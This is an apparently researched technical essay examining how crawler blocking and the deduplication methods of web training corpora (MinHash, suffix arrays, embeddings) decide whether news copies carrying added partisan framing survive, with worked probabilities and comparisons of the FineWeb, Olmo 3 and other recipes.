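The difference between left and right is less certain than the table suggests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted about 15,200 websites, not all of them news sites, by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. GPTBot was disallowed by 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience, 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. Both methods show that partisan sites are more open to crawling than sites in the middle, but only the method used in the table shows the right as clearly more open than the left.

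They report similar results for CCBot, the crawler that gathers Common Crawl. In September 2022, before sites rushed to block AI companies, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan sites barred CCBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found the same divergence between reliable and unreliable news sites. Reputable sites kept adding crawlers to their block lists up to May 2025, when a quarter of them barred more than ten AI crawlers, while misinformation sites hardly changed their lists.

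Other surveys lack this political breakdown but give a sense of how common blocking has become. In a study of almost 100 of the largest British and American news sites by the public relations platform BuzzStream, 75% blocked CCBot and 62% blocked GPTBot, according to Search Engine Journal. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a standards body for the news industry, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checks block CCBot. The rate is much lower among popular websites of all kinds. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found in November 2026 that 17.8% of those with a readable robots.txt file blocked CCBot.

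Some publishers have gone beyond robots.txt rules against named crawlers. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default and admit only those they have approved. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that digital news publishers in the US have also demanded that Common Crawl delete what it already holds. Deletion matters because a new robots.txt rule doesn't remove pages from old snapshots.

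Blocking has already changed the mix of sources. In the English part of FineWeb, outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of all state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Public broadcasters such as the BBC supplied most of the rest. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the steep rise after mid-2024 to publishers opting out, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

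The 93% figure partly reflects a change of label. The researchers applied 2025 ratings to every year, which class the US government's international broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the rise is still large, from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar shift in FineWeb. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose. They do not claim that blocking caused this.

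A developer can also apply the rules retroactively, by removing sites that have since opted out. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) lists the largest sites that a corpus loses this way. They include ten news sites with around a billion tokens in total, among them the BBC, the Guardian, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

### How a copy can outlast the original

If the city newspaper in the wage story blocks CCBot and the taxpayers' campaign group does not, Common Crawl saves only the version with the note about the diner. Deduplication then finds no match for that page and keeps it, regardless of the rule for choosing which copy survives.

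This is less likely for a story with many plain copies. Imagine that each plain copy is on a neutral site with a 58% chance of barring the crawler, that the single framed copy is on a right-leaning site with a 4% chance, and that all sites decide independently. With k plain copies, the probability that only the framed copy gets into the crawl is

0.58ᵏ × 0.96.

The chance that every site with a plain copy blocks crawlers is about 56% for one copy, 6% for five and 0.4% for ten. These figures assume that sites decide independently, but a company that owns fifty local papers may set one rule for all of them. Even so, crawlers can probably still find plain copies of agency reports with dozens of customers, even if Reuters blocks every crawler from its own site. Exclusive stories that only one or two partisan sites copy are more likely to be available only with the added partisan text.

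Blocking can also affect articles that Common Crawl saved before the newspaper changed its rules. The crawler will not return to the newspaper's page, but it can keep returning to the campaign group's page, which will then have the later crawl date. The K2-V2 and Olmo 3 developers prefer newer documents to older ones, which tends to favor the copy on the site that still allows crawling. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

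Licensing deals reduce the effect for some companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so OpenAI could have the original of an article when developers who depend on Common Crawl can find only a copy.

There may be few such articles, since right-wing sites other than the Drudge Report seldom copied mainstream American articles in the 2018 newsroom data. But those data date from before AI companies gave publishers a reason to block crawlers, and nobody has checked how many of the originals are missing from newer crawls.

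### How to count added framing

There appears to be no published count of the partisan text that republishers add to news in any training corpus. The closest work is on scripted news in China. A search for such news in the multilingual corpus CulturaX had a match rate of 1.64%, but that figure measures government-directed text, not text added by republishers.

The tools for a direct count already exist. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine for four open corpora, including C4 and Dolma, with 5 trillion tokens in total. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so the engine can count them by finding the first and last. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine can also retrieve documents that contain a combination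 of phrases.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index to cover more text, including three unfiltered Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. WIMBD, a toolkit by Elazar and colleagues, can also find every document that contains a phrase.

Fixed notices are the easiest text to search for. A search for "without charge to any" together with either "legitimate news publisher" or "eligible news publisher" should find both known versions of the Daily Caller News Foundation's notice. Notices like this get into training data. Elazar and colleagues found that one of the most common ten-token sequences in C4 comes from a standard blog notice that begins "You can follow any responses to this entry".

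A researcher would then need to open a random sample of the results. Some would be the foundation's own articles, pages that explain its terms, or repeated captures of one address. The rest would be republished copies with a notice, and the notice is weak added framing at most. The same search would work for a partisan slogan if the researcher knew its wording in advance. The method would miss one-off editor's notes and overrepresent publishers that require a standard notice.

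Cleaning would also distort the count. C4's makers deleted repeated paragraphs, so most copies of a notice may be gone even where the article remains. Much repeated text survived, however, and Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence in C4 more than 61,000 times. They also warn that removing repeated passages could strip the attribution from an article and leave its content. A low count of notices could therefore mean either that there were few republished copies or that cleaning had removed the notices.

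Searching for the articles themselves would be a better method. The researcher could take 1,000 agency reports and choose a distinctive sentence from the middle of each, avoiding quotations because other reporters may have used them too. A search for that sentence would find most copies, whatever the republisher had added above or below it. Software could then mark every difference from the agency's version. Two readers who did not know which site each copy came from could judge whether the differences were added framing. This method would find one-off notes, and even changes like those Fox News made to AP articles.

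The result would be the share of republished copies that have added framing, not just their number. If 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen copies had added framing, the estimate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 4%. The true uncertainty would be larger, because copies of the same article are not independent and the readers would sometimes disagree.

Searching for a sentence from the original article would still miss some copies with added partisan text. Republishers may cut that sentence, AI rewrites share too few words with the original, and extraction software may delete a slogan or headline before anyone can search for it. A sample drawn only from the AP would also miss whatever republishers do to articles from ProPublica or the Daily Caller.

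Researchers can't measure the effect of deduplication with the existing indexes, because the raw snapshots that Xu and colleagues indexed are from 2025 and the filtered web corpus they indexed, DCLM-baseline, dates from 2024. They would have to deduplicate the 2025 snapshots and search them again for the same articles.

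## How deduplication methods treat an article with text added

The result of such a test would depend on how the researchers removed duplicates. Some methods compare whole documents, while others search for repeated passages inside them. If a page adds a partisan note to a news agency report, deduplication may keep the whole page, remove it, or remove only the report and leave the note.

### Exact hashes and web addresses

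The simplest method gives each document a hash, a short code calculated from its text. Identical texts have the same hash, and even a one-character difference almost always produces a different hash, so software can delete any document whose hash matches an earlier one. Some programs standardise the text first so that trivial differences don't change the hash. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of CCNet, a cleaning program for Common Crawl.

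Exact hashing removes repeated captures of the wage story and copies that other sites ran unchanged. The campaign group's page has a different hash, so both the report and the note about the diner stay in the data.

The RealNews test compares only the first 100 characters, so it misses copies with a note added at the top but removes those with a slogan added at the end. It can also delete articles that are not copies. If every page on a site opens with the same 100-character banner and text extraction doesn't remove it, the test keeps only one of the site's articles.

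URL matching keeps one document for each web address. It removes many repeated captures, but it can't detect republished articles, because each republisher's copy has a different address. It also misses duplicates when one page has several addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which documents a large web corpus, reports many duplicate pairs whose addresses differed only in their parameters, the part after the question mark. When a page changes between two visits, URL matching determines which version stays. Fox News restored the original wording of an altered quotation in one of its AP articles after publication, so a crawler could have saved both versions of that page.

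### MinHash and the length of the addition

MinHash allows for differences between copies. It relies on a measure that Broder defined in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* for finding web pages that are "roughly the same". The first step is to split each text into *shingles*, or runs of n consecutive words. A shingle that occurs twice in a document counts once, so "a rose is a rose is a rose" has only three different four-word shingles. The *Jaccard similarity* of two documents, J, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together.

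A 600-word story has 596 five-word shingles, if none of them repeats. A republisher who appends a words keeps all 596 and creates a new ones, so

J = 596 / (596 + a).

Calculating J for every pair of documents in a web crawl would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it from a short fingerprint of each document. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the software records the smallest number for each document. When two documents are compared, every distinct shingle in the pair is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents record the same minimum only if they share that shingle, and the probability of this is J.

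One such comparison is a poor estimate, so the software repeats it with many hash functions and sorts the results into bands. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 functions in 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if all eight minimums agree in at least one band. The chance of that is J⁸ for a given band, so the chance of a match somewhere is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

| Original length | Words added at the end | J | Chance of a match |
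| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 words | 10 | 0.98 | Almost 100% |
| 600 words | 60 | 0.91 | 99.98% |
| 600 words | 150 | 0.80 | 92% |
| 600 words | 300 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 150 words | 150 | 0.49 | 5% |

A one-line editor's note on a normal news story therefore doesn't affect whether it matches the original. A long commentary often prevents a match, as does a medium-length addition to a short news brief. The chance of a match also depends on the number and size of the bands. With 450 bands of 20 hashes, it is 99.4% for 150 added words and 12% for 300. This setting gives a much sharper cut-off but requires 9,000 hashes per document.

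The position of the added words also matters, because each insertion breaks the shingles that span it. If a hostile republisher inserts ten six-word comments at different points in the story, those 60 words break 40 of the original shingles and create 100 new ones. J falls to 0.80, the same as for 150 words added at the end. Replacing words has less effect. If an editor replaces a two-word phrase in three places, as Fox News did with the AP's terms for transgender medicine, J is still 0.94 and a match is practically certain.

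Some developers check each match afterwards with a stricter measure. Lee and colleagues used a limit of one edit for every five words, so a 600-word story with 150 words added, for a total of 750, is right at the threshold.

### How the plain version links its copies

Two framed copies resemble each other less than either resembles the original. If two republishers each append 150 words of their own, their pages share 596 of 896 shingles, so J is 0.67. The pages have a 42% chance of matching each other, while each has a 92% chance of matching the original.

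Most pipelines still put both framed copies in one cluster if each matches the plain version. When the collection includes the plain version, all three pages end up in one cluster about 85% of the time. Without it, the chance that the two framed copies form a cluster falls back to 42%, and more often than not both stay in the corpus.

When the added text is longer, deduplication can raise the share of framed copies. Suppose there are 15 identical plain copies of the wage story and five copies that each add a different 300-word commentary. Each commentary page has a 58% chance of not matching the plain version, so on average about three of the five remain as separate documents. MinHash reduces all the other pages to one. The share of framed copies rises from a quarter before deduplication to about three quarters afterwards.

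Jaccard similarity falls as the added text grows, even though the whole report is still on the page. Broder defined a second measure, containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number in the document a researcher wants to find inside the other, in this case the plain story. If a page reproduces the story without interruption, the story's containment in that page is 1, however long the commentary. *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014) explains that researchers adopted containment because Jaccard similarity often penalises differences in length for no good reason. Containment is harder to use at scale because it needs fingerprints that grow with the document, whereas Broder's fixed-size fingerprints can estimate Jaccard similarity.

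*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds passages of one text inside another by recording the positions of selected shingles. If a page starts with a 200-character note and then reproduces the report, every shingle of the report comes 200 characters later than in the original. The program looks for long chains of matches with nearly the same shift. In a test on three corpora, it distinguished copied passages from merely similar text almost perfectly, while MinHash did badly.

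FindMyText is a tool for searching a corpus, and using containment to clean one would create another problem. The version with commentary contains the agency's entire report, so a rule that deletes any document contained in another would delete the report and keep the version with commentary.

### One notice under many articles

A licence notice or a standard slogan appears under many different articles, whereas in the examples above many pages share one article and differ in the text around it. Whole-document methods remove little of this repeated text. Two unrelated 600-word stories with the same 60-word slogan share 56 of 1,256 shingles, so J is 0.04. Such pages almost never match, so both stay in the data with their copies of the slogan.

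But when articles are very short, a notice can cause false matches. If a site publishes 60-word briefs, each followed by the same 150 words of notices, any two of these pages have a J of 0.55 and match about 11% of the time, although the briefs have nothing in common. Clustering makes this worse because each false match can connect further pages. A site with thousands of such briefs could lose more than half of them.

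Alonso and colleagues reduced false matches between news articles that share a notice by giving less weight to phrases that occur in many documents. Their version of Jaccard similarity takes each phrase's weight in the two articles, adds up the smaller weights, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Phrases from a notice that appears on thousands of pages then count for very little, so the shared notice doesn't cause a false match, though it stays in the text.

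*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, another fingerprinting method, tended to match long documents that were not copies. The developers therefore used SimHash only for documents of up to 6,000 characters, which includes most news stories, and searched longer ones for repeated passages.

### Removing repeated lines and paragraphs

Software has to work on parts of documents to remove a notice without removing the page. It can, for example, hash every line or paragraph and delete any that have occurred before. Penedo and colleagues note that OSCAR was deduplicated this way by line, CC-100 by paragraph and C4 by windows of three lines.

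Paragraph-level deduplication removes a repeated slogan from every page but one if the slogan is in its own paragraph. A one-off editor's note stays because no other page has it. The article's own paragraphs are also repeated, so what happens to them depends on which occurrence the software keeps. If it keeps the first one it processes, the first page retains the entire report and all later copies retain only what their republishers added. If it picks an occurrence at random for each paragraph, the report's paragraphs are scattered across the sites. A 12-paragraph story on 20 sites would leave an average of 0.6 paragraphs per page, next to that site's own note.

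The Fox News version of an AP report mostly repeats the AP's paragraphs, but an editor has replaced a term in a few of them. If the AP's version comes first, removing duplicate lines or paragraphs deletes everything in the Fox version except the altered passages.

A minimum length can remove many of the leftovers. In one variant, Penedo and colleagues dropped any document with fewer than three sentences after line removal. This rule would remove the one-sentence note about the diner, but a paragraph of commentary could easily stay.

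### Removing repeated passages with suffix arrays

*Substring deduplication* finds long repeated passages wherever they begin and end. Lee and colleagues join all documents into one text and build a suffix array, which lists the starting position of every suffix in alphabetical order. The Infini-gram search engine uses the same kind of list. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Repeated text ends up side by side, as in "ana" and "anana", so the software only has to compare neighbours and mark those that begin with the same 50 or more tokens, roughly 40 English words.

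Removing repeated passages deletes long notices that MinHash leaves in place. A 50-token threshold would remove the Daily Caller News Foundation's notice from its articles, but the notice is too short for the 500-byte threshold in *Olmo 3*. Short slogans stay at either threshold unless the text next to them also repeats, and so do notes that appear only once.

The method can also remove the article itself. Lee and colleagues describe deleting a repeated passage from one of the two documents that share it, which would leave one copy of the report. But *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* notes that its version deletes every copy. If MinHash keeps both a plain page and a framed page, this version then removes the report from both, leaving the plain page empty and the framed page with only commentary on a report that is no longer in the corpus.

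In the example with 300-word commentaries, about four pages remained after MinHash, and usually one of them had no added text. Deleting every repeated passage would leave three commentaries and no report. RefinedWeb's developers discarded documents with fewer than 20 characters left, but even the sentence about the diner has 47 and would be kept. It isn't clear from that sentence alone which vote it refers to, so a model could hardly learn anything about minimum wages from it. A 300-word commentary probably names the bill and could still create a political association.

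*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* compares deletion with two other ways to handle a repeated passage:

- Masking leaves the passage in the document but does not train the model to predict it. For a framed copy, the model would read the agency's report as context and learn to predict only the note. This seems like the worst option for political slant, because the note keeps its link to the event and is the only part that trains the model.
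- Dropping removes the whole document if it contains too much repeated text, for example more than 20%. This would delete the framed copies and the plain one together, and the story would be lost.

The RefinedWeb developers chose deletion. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* reports that experiments with dropping and masking gave similar results on later tasks. But performance on general tasks doesn't show which option leaves more partisan framing in the data.

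The Olmo 3 developers added a rule for short unique fragments between deleted passages. Their software removes a whole span of text if the span begins and ends with repeated 500-byte passages and repeated passages cover at least 80% of it. It would remove an editor's comment of up to about 150 words in the middle of a 600-word report, along with the report. It would keep the same comment above or below the report, where republishers usually put their notes, because the comment would have repeated text on only one side.

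### Comparing meaning instead of wording

None of these methods can detect a rewritten article, such as those that DC Weekly produced with an OpenAI model. Methods that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, like those in the Slovenian news agency study, might detect one. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes one such method, SemDeDup, which first sorts documents into broad groups by their embeddings. Within each group, it looks for pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and keeps one document from each set of duplicates.

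A short note barely changes the embedding of a 600-word story, so the framed and plain versions would probably count as duplicates. A long commentary would change it more. Two independent reports on the same vote might also count as duplicates. Texts with similar embeddings can take different sides, so the method might delete a neutral report and keep a slanted rewrite. Embeddings can also group pages by template instead of content. *D4* (2023), which uses them to select training text, found dense clusters of near-identical pages, such as listings of parks by county.

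SemDeDup chooses which copy to keep by its distance from the centre of the broad group. The survey describes the method as keeping the document closest to the centre, but the code that *FairDeDup* (2024) reproduces keeps the farthest one. Keeping the farthest document might favour the version of a news story with the most added text, but this is uncertain because the centre is an average over many different stories. FairDeDup, designed for images with captions, keeps the item most similar to whichever social group is least represented so far. A developer could try something similar for political slant, but would first need a reliable way to measure it.

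### Which copy remains

Suppose a cluster has n copies, k of them with added framing, and the software keeps one at random, as Penedo and colleagues did. The chance that the surviving copy is framed is

k / n.

If 5 of 20 copies are framed, the framed share is 25%. If 14 of the 15 neutral copies were never crawled, the share rises to 5 out of 6, or 83%.

Exact hashing can have the same effect as missing pages. *Olmo 3* describes its use before MinHash as technically redundant, a way to save computing time. The extra step doesn't change how many duplicates are removed, but it can change which version stays. If the 15 neutral copies are identical, exact hashing reduces them to one, and MinHash then chooses between one neutral and five framed copies. If the choice is random, the chance that a framed copy survives rises from 25% to 83%. The same is true under the Olmo 3 rule, which keeps the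 latest capture, if crawl dates are unrelated to framing. In practice, neutral copies often have different credits or datelines, so the chance would usually be between these two figures.

Keeping one page at random from a cluster of near-duplicates reduces the story's weight in training but doesn't change the expected share of pages with added partisan text. If five of the 20 pages in a cluster have such text, the page kept has a one-in-four chance of having it.

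Across many stories, the overall share of framed pages can still change, because deduplication gives a story with two copies as much weight as one with a hundred. For example, if an agency report has 5 framed copies out of 100 and an exclusive has 1 out of 2, about 6% of the pages are framed before deduplication. Afterwards, the expected share is 27.5%, the average of 5% and 50%. If partisan sites add notes mainly to stories that few others republish, deduplication will increase the proportion of framed news.

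A fixed rule for choosing which duplicate to keep can introduce its own bias. The software in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a way to build multilingual corpora, keeps whichever copy it processed first. If it processes sites in a fixed order, it could keep every duplicated story from a partisan site near the start and remove every one from a partisan site at the end. Choosing at random gives each site its share of the kept copies over thousands of stories.

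One of Broder's suggestions might lead to a better rule for this purpose. To speed up comparisons, he proposed representing a cluster by the fingerprints that occur in the most members. A developer could also keep the page that best matches those fingerprints. Since each editor's note appears on only one page, this would tend to favour the version without added text, but it would fail if most of the copies had the same slogan.

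### When several copies remain

Developers sometimes deduplicate each snapshot separately. If a cluster appears in s snapshots, up to s copies can then remain. Each has a k/n chance of being framed, so the chance that at least one is framed is

1 − (1 − k/n)ˢ.

Suppose each of ten snapshots contains 20 copies of an article, 5 of them framed, and deduplication keeps one copy per snapshot at random. The chance that at least one framed copy survives is 94%. On average, 2.5 of the ten surviving copies are framed, which is a quarter, the same share as before deduplication.

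Splitting a collection into smaller batches, or shards, has the same effect. The Olmo 3 developers ran MinHash separately on 32 shards. If they assigned documents at random, 20 slightly different copies of a story would fall into about 15 shards on average, leaving about 15 copies. The versions of the wage story from the newspaper, the television station and the campaign group would usually all survive, because they would usually be in different shards and the software wouldn't compare them.

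Other developers keep duplicates on purpose. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on an open language model, argues that repetition can be a sign of quality, for instance when different users repost a well-regarded article. For agency news, repetition may only show how many customers the agency has. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping several near-duplicates from each cluster and recording how many snapshots and domains each document appears in. These counts would help a researcher tell repeated captures from republishing.

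A more common approach is to keep one copy and repeat it during training. *K2-V2* calls control over this repetition the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, recorded the size of each cluster to allow experiments with such repetition. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, describes weighting documents in proportion to the size of their cluster, with a cap for very large clusters that are probably spam or boilerplate.

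Repeating the kept page restores a story's original weight but not its original mix of versions. Without deduplication, the cluster of 20 would contribute 15 neutral pages and five with different partisan notes. If a developer keeps one page at random and repeats it 20 times, there is a 25% chance that all 20 copies carry the same partisan note and a 75% chance that none carries a note.

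## How well deduplication works on news, and what corpus builders do

The match rates calculated so far assume clean text with one tidy addition. Measuring how well a method works on real news requires a collection in which people have already identified every copy. This is hardly possible for a web crawl, because a copy of any page could be anywhere in it.

### A test on old newspapers

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* by using American newspapers from 1920 to 1977. Newspapers printed each agency report within a narrow range of dates, so annotators could find every copy by reading a day or two of news. The resulting dataset, NEWS-COPY, has 27,210 articles and 122,876 pairs of duplicates.

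To label a full day of front pages, the team first used software to group all articles that shared at least 1% of their five-word shingles. Trained students then split groups that were wrongly combined, merged groups that belonged together and checked every article left on its own. Two annotators who labelled the same 8,512 pairs agreed on 98.1% of them.

Two articles counted as duplicates if they came from the same original, however heavily a newspaper had cut it. Separate reports of one event did not count, nor did updated versions with new facts. The team left out headlines because local papers wrote their own, so the test can't show how a slanted headline affects a method's results.

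Silcock and colleagues then compared four methods on 14,211 articles from 1930 and 1974. The first, hashing, uses MinHash. The second, n-gram overlap, calculates the Jaccard similarity of every pair directly. The third, a bi-encoder, is a neural network that turns each article into an embedding. The team trained it on labelled pairs so that copies get similar embeddings. The fourth, re-ranking, adds another network, which compares the full wording of the pairs that the bi-encoder rates as most similar.

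The scores below are adjusted Rand indexes, which measure how well a method's clusters agree with the human ones. A perfect match scores 100, and random grouping scores about 0.

| Method | Both years | 1930 | 1974 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hashing | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| N-gram overlap | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Re-ranking | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The neural methods are clearly more accurate, but much of their lead comes from the 1930 text, where the software that converts page scans to text made more mistakes. On the cleaner 1974 text, n-gram overlap is only 7 points behind the bi-encoder. Web pages have no scanning errors, so the gap on web news may be even smaller.

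The hashing also used only 10 hash functions, compared with FineWeb's 112, but this probably matters little, since the exact Jaccard calculation did hardly better. An off-the-shelf embedding model for judging similarity of meaning, which the team had not trained on copies, scored 70.0, below hashing. This suggests that embedding methods like SemDeDup may work poorly on news.

### Why a partisan note is easier to handle than a bad scan

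Scanning errors lower Jaccard similarity far more than an added note does, because they are scattered through the text. Suppose the software misreads one word in 20, at random, in each of two copies. A five-word shingle is intact in both copies with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so J is 0.43. Adding a 60-word note to a clean 600-word story leaves J at 0.91. The duplicates in the NEWS-COPY test had an average J of 0.23, so the hashing score understates how well MinHash would do on short editor's notes.

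Cuts are more relevant, because web republishers shorten articles too. If a site runs only the first 300 words of the 600-word wage story, J falls to 0.50. If it also adds 150 words of commentary, J falls to 0.40, and the page has only about a 1% chance of being matched with the original under FineWeb's settings. If the site adds the same commentary to the complete story, the chance of a match is 92%. A partisan page that quotes half a report and disputes it will therefore nearly always get past deduplication.

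The bi-encoder's mistakes follow a different pattern. Silcock and colleagues examined 50 pairs that it had wrongly matched, and 48 were separate reports of the same event. One pair was two AP reports on a 1974 vote in the House of Representatives to raise the minimum wage. Merging two agency reports does not harm political balance, but the method might also merge an agency report with a partisan site's own account of the vote. The rule for choosing which copy to keep would then determine which account a model learns from.

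Of 50 duplicates that the bi-encoder missed, 16 had very bad scans, and in 15 one copy was missing its opening paragraphs. A missing opening matters because the bi-encoder processes only the first 512 tokens of an article, or about 400 words. A slogan added at the end of the wage story would therefore not affect the result, but with 400 words of commentary added at the top, the bi-encoder would process none of the original report.

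### Copies that hashing missed on the web

Silcock and colleagues also applied the bi-encoder to about 13 million web news articles from the news portion of C4. This portion is also called RealNews, but it is smaller than the corpus that Lee and colleagues studied.

The hashing settings from the newspaper test worked badly here. They produced 40 times as many duplicate pairs as the bi-encoder, and many were false. The team switched to ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8, which gave these results:

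| | Bi-encoder | Hashing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate clusters | 323,913 | 30,844 |
| Articles in those clusters | 902,019 | 81,994 |
| Clusters that only this method found | 307,080 | 7,195 |
| False matches among those clusters | 20% | 44% |

If the error rate is 20%, hashing missed roughly 245,000 real clusters. That rate comes from a sample of only 50 clusters, so it could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

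The tenfold difference probably exaggerates the weakness of hashing. C4's makers had already deleted repeated three-line passages, which removed many of the unedited copies that hashing finds most easily. Most of the remaining copies had been edited.

News aggregators often make small edits before they publish, and the printed examples are consistent with this. In one cluster, a report about Donald Trump's complaints against social media companies appears with and without a photo caption at the top. Another cluster has two versions of a story about a cottage next to a lighthouse, with different wording throughout. None of the five randomly chosen clusters contains a partisan note. The examples are good evidence that edited copies remain in a cleaned corpus, but they don't show how many of the edits are political.

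Computing time is one reason why developers of large corpora still prefer hashing. The bi-encoder took just under 12 hours on one graphics processor to process 10 million newspaper articles, while hashing took less than 4 hours. The Olmo 3 developers had 12.7 billion documents at the same stage. Calculating embeddings for all of them would take about 11,000 processor-hours, which a large developer could afford. But the time needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of documents, and would reach around 5 million hours. A developer would have to use approximate search, or apply the method only to news pages from the same week.

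### SpotSigs and later tests

In 2008, Theobald and colleagues introduced SpotSigs, a method designed specifically for news, to match pages that carry the same article among different menus and advertisements. It starts a shingle only at common words such as "the" and "is", and each shingle consists of the next few less common words. Menus contain few such common words, so most shingles come from the article. *A Fast Text Similarity Measure for Large Document Collections* (2018) credits SpotSigs with showing that some parts of a page affect measured similarity more than others.

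SpotSigs removes differences between website designs, which extraction software now does before deduplication starts. It would not remove added framing such as an editor's note, because the note is written in normal sentences and SpotSigs would treat it as part of the article.

Alonso and colleagues tested their weighted similarity measure, which builds on SpotSigs, against human judgements and found it significantly better than earlier methods. They released the judgements, including labels for 456 pairs of pages, with a list of about 5.5 million pages that are probably news. A researcher could mark which of those pairs differ by a partisan note and use them as a small test of how well deduplication handles such changes.

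Newer comparisons are less informative about news. *LSHBloom* (2024) reports that its faster method performed almost exactly like MinHash on artificial collections of 50,000 documents, 10% to 90% of which were duplicates.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares deduplication methods by the benchmark scores of models trained on the deduplicated text. MinHash alone did worse than MinHash combined with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the word sequences the software has already processed. Most developers care about benchmark scores, but a method could improve them while missing most republished news.

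### What the recipes have in common, and where they differ

The table compares six recipes for web text. MinHash has no sharp threshold, so the figure for RefinedWeb is the Jaccard similarity at which its settings match half of all pairs.

| Corpus | What the software compares | Threshold | Snapshots | Copy that stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | Windows of three lines | Identical text | Only one used | One occurrence |
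| RefinedWeb | Documents, then long passages | 0.72 for documents | Apparently together | One document, but no copy of a repeated passage |
| FineWeb | Documents | 0.75 | Separately | A random one |
| DCLM-baseline | Word sequences, with a Bloom filter | No Jaccard threshold | In 10 batches | The first processed |
| Dolma 3, for Olmo 3 | Documents, then long passages | 0.80 for documents | Together, in 32 batches | The latest capture |
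| FLUX | Word sequences, with a Bloom filter | No Jaccard threshold | Two, together | The first processed |

Small differences in the threshold can determine whether a framed copy counts as a duplicate. When the wage story has 300 words of commentary at the end, FineWeb's settings match it with the plain version 42% of the time. The Olmo 3 developers check each suspected match by calculating the actual Jaccard similarity. Here it is 0.67, which is too low to count as a match, so the framed page stays unless other versions of the story link the two pages.

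*Zyda* (2024) describes another open corpus, deduplicated at a threshold of only 0.40, with settings that would match the two pages more than 99% of the time. The low threshold also removed more text, cutting the collection from 2 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, compared with 1.5 trillion at a threshold of 0.80. The developers noticed that it found a different kind of duplicate, including the same content in different formats.

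Developers often deduplicate in batches because their computers can't hold a whole corpus in memory. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports that deduplicating all of a corpus's sources together took 1.4 terabytes of memory. *FLUX* (2026) describes using one Bloom filter for two Common Crawl snapshots from late 2025, which removed about 34% of the text. The developers would have to split the work to cover all 116 snapshots.

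Deduplicating a corpus in separate batches leaves many duplicates behind. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-baseline, researchers ran MinHash over finished corpora to see how much more it would remove. It would have removed nothing from the public version of RefinedWeb, but 45% of the 2 billion documents in their own recreation, which they had deduplicated in 16 batches.

Deduplication that always keeps the most recent capture of a page replaces many older versions. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus built with this rule, which the Olmo 3 developers also used. In that corpus, fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 remained, and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020.

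The preference for the latest version in *Olmo 3* is not strict, because before MinHash the developers reduced identical texts to one arbitrarily chosen copy. For example, the crawler might have saved the newspaper's wage story in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and the campaign group's version in 2022. If the developers kept only the 2018 capture of the newspaper's story, the campaign group's version would count as the latest, even though the newspaper's story was still online in 2024.

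*Olmo 3* is also inconsistent about what happens to repeated passages. The main text describes keeping at least one occurrence, while the appendix describes removing every occurrence. With a repeated wire story, the first method would keep one complete report, and the second would keep only the notes added around it.

### Why removing more duplicates did not help FineWeb

Penedo and colleagues ran the best-documented experiment on whether to deduplicate snapshots together or separately. Their 96 snapshots contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. For each version of the data, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on a random sample of 350 billion tokens and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge.

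They first deduplicated all snapshots together, working from the newest to the oldest and removing pages that matched anything in the snapshots already processed. Only 4 trillion tokens remained, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. Yet a model trained on the remaining text was barely better than one trained on text that hadn't been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

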